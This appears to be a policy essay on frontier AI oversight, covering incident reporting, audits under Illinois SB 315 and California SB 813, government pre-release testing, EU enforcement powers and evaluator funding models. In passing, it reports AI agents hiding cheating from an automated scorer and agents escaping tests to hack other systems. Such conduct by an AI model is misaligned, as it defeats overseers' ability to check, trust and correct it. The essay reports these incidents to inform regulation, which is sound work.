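California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that such laws rely mainly on documents the developer writes about itself. Each company decides what to promise, though the state can penalise it for breaking a promise or making a false statement.

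What developers must report depends on how the law defines an incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the newest of these state laws, gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". Stolen or altered model weights and loss of control both count only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold for such a risk is as high as in California's SB 53.

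The attack on Hugging Face did none of this. OpenAI would have had to report it only under the remaining part of the definition, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents tried to hide their cheating from an automated scorer, but OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that this didn't meet the definition. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the California and New York laws have nearly identical definitions, so the same doubt would arise under them.

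### Compulsory audits

#### Illinois

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Parts of the law take effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

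Each developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. In return, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Without notes, the auditor could struggle to defend its conclusions later.

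The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied, and any serious departures from the rules
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them
- the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a reason for each redaction. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The Act does not give officials a right to the full version, but if they hold one, the Act protects it from public records requests.

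The main limitation is that the auditor checks compliance, not safety. If a developer's framework promises to test once a year whether its models can help with biological weapons, the developer complies by running that test, even if experts think it should test every new model. The audit can still expose important failures. For example, the framework has to cover risks from internal use, so an auditor could report a developer that had written almost nothing about them.

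#### California and other states

On 9 September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to check whether AI systems meet requirements. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending them. AB 1405, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists as chapter 178 of that year's statutes, creates a register of AI auditors. Ramos reported that the governor's office called the two laws the country's first standards for independent AI audits.

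SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. Hiring one does not give a developer immunity, since a court may treat the audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. The law could still be useful in Illinois, where developers will need competent auditors and could look for them on California's list.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list similar efforts elsewhere. Connecticut has a pilot with up to five of these organizations, Virginia is studying the idea, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

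#### Europe's code of practice

Developers can follow a code of practice to meet their duty under the EU's AI Act to assess and reduce serious risks. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, developers who sign the code must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

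The code requires outside evaluation unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer might also find nobody willing because it offered unattractive terms, so anyone reviewing such a claim should ask to see them.

#### Federal proposals

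Congress has not passed an audit requirement. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess very large developers every six months. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also proposes audits twice a year. It would override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct.

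### Testing by governments

GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that in 2026 the three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. On 2 June Trump signed an order for a broader scheme, which is also voluntary.

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how the order works. A developer submits a model, and officials measure its hacking ability with a classified benchmark. If the model crosses a threshold, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. Officials may also help choose those partners, but the order contains no selection criteria. The order states that nothing in the scheme is mandatory or part of a licensing system, according to CyberScoop's *Trump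 administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

Government testers can use secret knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that private evaluators lack, but under this scheme they can only advise a developer to wait. The public also cannot judge their work. In September 2026 a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework, objecting that the process was confidential (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish how many models it tested, for how long, and how often developers made changes as a result.

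### The power to block

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. According to TNW, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also lets the Commission order a company to withdraw a model. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so they can start selling it and continue until the Commission acts.

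The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, including such tests. If they are right, the Commission could stop sales of a finished model but not internal tests like those that led to the attacks.

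In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger US regulation, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period would cover internal use, which rules about releases miss. Amodei opposes a general pause.

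How useful a blocking power is depends on how much evidence officials need to use it. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Officials could seldom prove that in time, especially as most of the evidence would come from the developer. It would make more sense to require less evidence for a short delay and more for a lasting ban.

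### A model finished in early 2028

Suppose an American developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue finishes training a frontier model on 10 January 2028. Its staff start using the model that day, and the company plans to release it in the United States and Europe on 1 March. It has signed the White House accord and the European code. Suppose also that the rules in the table have not changed by then.

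| Rule | What the developer must do | Does an outsider check? | Can anyone refuse the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Run internal controls and report to a board committee (not legally binding) | Yes, an auditor the developer chooses | Only the company's own leaders |
| US government testing | Nothing, unless it volunteers | Possibly, for up to 30 days | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and a report on the model | No | No |
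| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly audit | Yes, but perhaps after the release | No |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing | Only if the developer wants it | No |
| EU AI Act and its code | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report to the Commission's AI Office | Yes, with two exceptions | The Commission can restrict or withdraw sales in the EU |

Illinois requires the developer to hire an auditor in 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The developer could hire one in December, nine months after the release, and publish the report in 2029. Only the European code would normally bring in an outside evaluator before the release on 1 March.

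If that evaluator found a serious danger in February, the developer would still decide what to do. The Commission could keep the model off the European market, but it couldn't stop the developer from selling it in the United States or using it in its own laboratories. Illinois and California would receive regular summaries of the risks of internal use but would have no power to stop it.

The penalties also differ. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to an earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly. This developer earns $1 million in about half an hour. Its maximum European fine would be $600 million.

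The state laws may not survive unchanged until 2028. An executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, and the Justice Department set up a task force to sue over them. The task force had filed no lawsuits by March 2026, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict about audits and incident reports. The accord would probably not qualify, since it does not require incident reports.

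### Who pays and who chooses

A developer that both pays and chooses its evaluator can hire whoever seems most lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many risky mortgage securities got top ratings, which investors trusted.

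| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Illinois's SB 315 | Evaluators compete to please |
| The company under review | The regulator, if it wishes | "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms | The regulator must first notice a problem |
| A levy on the industry | An independent fund | Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | It needs a law, and companies may lobby the fund |
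| Taxpayers | The state | Government AI institutes | Budget cuts, low salaries and political pressure |

Kalkar and colleagues favour the levy. Every developer that needed an evaluation would pay a fee into a fund, with higher fees for more complex work. IVOs would bid for each job by submitting a plan, and a committee would choose among the competent bidders. The developer could object to a bidder over a conflict of interest or lack of skill, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay the IVO in stages as the work progressed, whatever it found.

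One of the main precedents, the compulsory levy that American public companies pay to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is weaker than it looks. The levy funds the board, which inspects auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. A better precedent is the fee that drug makers pay towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines, because officials decide whether to approve them.

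Even paying the state does not help if companies can choose their regulator. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form, which moved it to a different federal regulator. That regulator depended on fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished it after the financial crisis. An AI levy should therefore go to one fund, or to several that developers cannot choose between.

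A voluntary fund is easier to start but depends on the company's goodwill. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust protects individual board members, but the board needs further money from Meta to continue.

Miles Brundage, who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing* and now heads the auditing institute AVERI, has suggested a shorter rule, that companies under audit "can pay but not select" their auditors. Illinois could adopt this rule without creating a large fund. It already makes developers share the cost of administering its law, so it could also have a state agency assign their auditors.

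### Whose questions the audits answer

Kalkar and colleagues complain more broadly that current rules mostly address developers' questions. The laws concentrate on frontier companies, their models and catastrophic risks. A school that wants to know whether an AI tutor works for its pupils gets little help from an audit of the developer's safety framework. One company might use a model to write emails while another uses the same model to reject job applicants, and only the second use may need an independent evaluation.

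They would attach each finding to a particular version and use, and require developers to share technical information with independent verification organizations (IVOs) that evaluate other companies' products. The sharing requirement would address a problem Michigan's state auditor faced when examining an algorithm used by the unemployment agency. The agency relied on an outside supplier for the data and could not provide them fully or on time.

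The authors have an interest in a wider market for evaluations, since they work for evaluation organisations and two of them run a project that tests AI in everyday use. There is also good reason to begin with frontier models, because one dangerous model can affect every product built on it, while laws on employment and consumer protection already cover some ordinary uses.

The complaint is most convincing for mid-sized harms. A chatbot that worsens some users' delusions, or an attack on one company, may fall far below the 50-casualty threshold and outside any existing inspector's job. Legislators could cover these cases by requiring developers to also report intrusions into outside systems and serious harm to individual users.

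### Inspectors who stay on site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. By law, the plants must give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC charges the plants' owners fees and can order a reactor to shut down. It also moves inspectors between sites so that they do not get too close to the staff.

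These powers do not guarantee that inspectors will notice a danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Inspectors had been at the plant while the hole grew, and the NRC had let the owner delay an inspection shutdown by several weeks.

Federal examiners also work inside the largest American banks. Dozens were at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its traders lost about $6 billion on complex bets, in the case known as the "London Whale". Senate investigators later found that the bank had kept important information from its examiners. Inspectors who work on site therefore still need the right to search the records.

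AI evaluators have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, since a reactor changes slowly and engineers understand how it works. Evaluators also have less power. METR's access at Anthropic may resemble that of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspector, but it comes from an agreement with the company, and METR cannot order Anthropic to stop anything. A law could give an embedded evaluator the right to report an urgent finding directly to an official who can order the company to stop.

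### Objections and replies

#### Capture by large companies

Large developers can shape the rules to fit what they already do, then cite their compliance as proof that they are safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and OpenAI has endorsed the matching state laws as the basis of a national standard, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Paperwork also costs small companies relatively more. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, called the audits an "expensive requirement" in Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026).

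Much of the complaint about cost doesn't apply to Illinois's law, because its revenue threshold exempts nearly all start-ups. A company's support for a law doesn't prove that the law is weak. A better test is whether the law makes the company do anything new. The disclosure rules mostly require what leading developers already did, but the compulsory audit goes further. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called such duties foundations, not an upper limit, in a statement quoted by Shaw Local. Legislators should therefore be wary of any federal law that replaces stricter state rules with the version the industry prefers.

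#### A small circle of evaluators

If the law requires audits, a few organisations will gain a great deal of influence. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and that many of them have professional and social ties to developers' staff. People who share ideas about AI risk may overlook the same problems, and friends may be reluctant to embarrass each other.

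Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, replied that specialist firms and big accounting companies could do the work. Accountants are less likely to mix with AI researchers but know less about the models, so mixed teams would be better than either group alone. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators with cases they cannot tell from real work. For example, a licensing body could hide a known fault in a set of records and see who finds it. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid an IVO to sell advice to a company it evaluates.

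#### Weak tests

TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the Illinois law would require private auditors to make "highly subjective" judgements without national standards. Unreliable testing is a greater danger if officials can block a model based on the result. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 4 of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the 95 safe ones, or 9 or 10 models. About 70% of the flagged models would then be safe.

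The same test would still be useful, because only about 1% of the models that passed would be dangerous, compared with 5% before testing. A sensible rule would respond to a bad result with a short delay and a different test, not an automatic ban. Kalkar and colleagues would also let an IVO report that it had too little evidence to decide. Compliance audits like Illinois's need less new science, since an auditor can often tell whether a company did what it promised.

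Better technology can solve some problems with testing. In August 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. Google could not see AVERI's questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights. This lets evaluators reuse secret questions. But some of Google's code stayed hidden, and Google's own services verified the enclave. Keeping questions secret also doesn't ensure that they measure the right thing.

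#### Delay

The Trump administration considered 90 days of government access to new models before it settled on up to 30. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If each model had to wait 90 days, its successor would often be ready before the review ended. Repairs to a model's safeguards might also have to wait, while foreign competitors carried on.

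Yearly audits avoid this problem because they need not delay any release. Reviews before release could be limited to large advances in ability, begin during training, and exempt urgent safety fixes. A delay that applies to every competitor also need not push anyone to release an unfinished model, as Qi's formulas implied. Foreign developers are still a difficulty, but a country can apply its rules to every model on sale there, as the EU does.

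#### A new unchecked power

A government that can stop a release could use that power to punish critics or favour allies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that officials' role in choosing early partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved when the order appeared in June. If the benchmark is classified, a company might be unable to tell whether a decision was honest or vindictive. Officials might also keep a model from the public so that they can use it themselves.

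Company executives who control a model's release can favour friends or keep the model for themselves, and so can government officials. A government also has police and an army, so its power over releases needs stronger limits. One body could write the standards, another could test the models and a third could decide on release, using published criteria and giving written reasons. An official could be allowed to delay a release for 30 days, but would need a judge's approval to extend the delay. The judge could examine secret evidence in private with the help of an independent expert. During the delay, neither the company nor the government should be allowed to use the model internally.
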